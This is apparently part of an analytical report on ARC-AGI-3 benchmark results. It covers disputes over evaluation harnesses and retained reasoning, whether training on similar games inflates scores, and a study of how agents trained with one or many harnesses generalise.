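With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately works things out in its reply, which the harness keeps. With reasoning off (bottom row), the adapter still added 61.5 points, although there should be little reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain probably comes from how the adapter handles the older conversation, which suggests that preserved reasoning is not its main advantage.

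TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the critics' case. Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that it repeated the comparison in its own coverage. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with the Standard harness, and values the harness because it tests every company's model under the same conditions.

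OpenAI replies that it trains and sells its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so a test without these features measures a product nobody uses. Chollet largely accepted this in July, when the argument was still about Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found it acceptable if they report settings and cost clearly. Since September, ARC Prize has reported the two conditions separately.

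TNW's headline goes too far, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games and so can't have solved them. The adapter also allows a fairer comparison with humans, since the people who set the baseline remembered their reasoning between moves. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, but only if they are equally used to working without their earlier reasoning, which nobody has shown. The dispute matters less for judging progress than it seems, because Astra is far ahead of Sol in both setups. Astra leads by 62.7% to 7.8% in the Standard harness and by 99.9% to 38.3% when both keep their reasoning, even though Sol's 38.3% comes from the easier public games.

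### What the models learned to do

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked at how two earlier models failed. Its researchers wrote down a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3* summarises some of the findings. In the game ka59, Claude Opus completed level 1 in 37 steps while wrongly believing that a click teleports the character. It then failed level 2, which requires exact matching of shapes. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, sometimes including the right one, but had trouble acting decisively on them. These examples are second-hand and rest on other models' judgements, so they are weak evidence of how common each failure was. The ka59 case still shows that a model can pass a first level with a wrong theory of the game.

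With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, which blind search could not do. In another harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a route-finder for the maze game tu93, programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and a program that checked its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize rightly treats that run as a result for the model and its tools together, since the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

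Despite this efficiency, Astra's 62.7% score cost about $26,000, or $475 per game, while a human attempt cost about $13 in fees.

Some of the early difficulty may have come from reading the grids rather than discovering the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated the logic of five public games in short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. Its preview version had scored 0.40% on the official test. The comparison is loose because the text versions could not reproduce all the spatial logic and the official games are harder.

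The Foundation disagrees. It concludes that models can perceive the grids well enough, citing a harness from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the public game TR87. But this harness let the model process earlier screens with Python code, which may be how the model got round the difficulty of perceiving them.

### Practice on similar games

Opus 5 brought the first large jump, and Anthropic developed it after the format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers it plausible that Anthropic trained the model on similar puzzles, with rewards for exploring and working out rules. ARC Prize attributes the jump to stronger logical reasoning. Both explanations could be right, because such training could have improved the model's reasoning.

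The best evidence on how far the gain extends comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a statistical tie with two other models, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind. The pattern can't show what Anthropic trained on, and one game is weak evidence about unfamiliar combinations. Witness results for Astra and the November models would be more useful now, since their ARC-AGI-3 scores leave almost no room to measure further improvement.

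Keeping the test games hidden prevents models from memorising them directly, although each test on a company's servers carries a small risk of a leak. Models can still train on similar games. A model that has trained on thousands of invented grid games may have learned that first levels introduce the controls, that some cells are buttons and that shapes often have to match. This would make the hidden games less new to the model than their secrecy suggests, but a high score would still have value because human testers bring similar habits from video games.

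Design effort can raise scores in much the same way. The winner of a 2025 preview competition reached 12.58% on three hidden games by combining search with a small network that learned which actions change the picture. The Duke harness, which was designed around three public games, had no effect on another public game, BP35, where Opus 4.6 stayed at 0.0%. The Foundation takes this as clear evidence that engineered harnesses don't transfer to unseen games. Its own example is more mixed, because TR87, where the harness did help, was not one of the three games either. According to ARC Prize, an entrant in the 2026 competition found that checks on public games were a poor guide to scores on hidden ones. A high public score alone is even weaker evidence of skill, since the Foundation has released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

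Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote in July that a simple extrapolation would have the benchmark saturated by the end of the year. Saturation took about two months. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change and progress towards generalisation, but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Every game has fixed rules, a definite goal and a small set of actions, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Success shows that a model can learn an unfamiliar game of this kind about as quickly as a person can. It doesn't show how the model would handle chance events or an environment with no definite way to win.

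### Overfitting to a harness

OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, so the Standard harness is outside their training distribution. Part of Astra's 37-point drop could therefore be a generalisation gap. The rest would come from losing the information the harness discards, which would hurt any model.

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured such a gap directly, though with much smaller models and office-style computer tasks instead of games. They divided a harness into five components: the system prompt, the tools, the observation format, the handling of earlier context and the prescribed workflow. Three versions of each component gave 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. They trained on 18 of these, chosen so that each version of one component appeared exactly twice with each version of every other component, and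 tested on 18 others. They also tested on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, which was not built from these components.

The figures are percentage success rates for the larger of the two models on new tasks from one benchmark. The base harness is the one the single-harness agent trained with.

| Reinforcement learning | Base harness | 18 unseen harnesses | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8 | 37.6 |
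| With one harness | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| With 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The two trained agents performed about equally with the base harness, but on unseen harnesses the first lost 11.7 points and the second lost 1.0. Testing only with the base harness would have missed this difference. The first agent still did much better than the untrained model on unseen harnesses, so it had learned more than how to use its own harness, but nearly half of its apparent gain depended on that harness.

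The 18 unseen harnesses are a fairly easy test because they recombine components that the second agent had practised with. Claude Code differs more from the training harnesses, and the second agent's lead shrank from 10.5 points to 3.6 there. On another benchmark, PinchBench, training with one harness did not improve results in Claude Code. The untrained model succeeded in 51.5% of tasks, the single-harness agent in 50.3% and the agent trained with 18 harnesses in 59.8%.

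Training with more harnesses did not always improve results. The smaller model's success rate on unseen harnesses was 37.3% after training with one harness, 48.8% with three well-chosen ones and 52.8% with the chosen 18. Training with 18 random harnesses gave 47.9%, slightly less than with the well-chosen three. Training with all 243 also gave a lower success rate than the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the harnesses used in the test. Every agent trained for the same number of steps, so the agent trained with 243 harnesses had far less practice with each.
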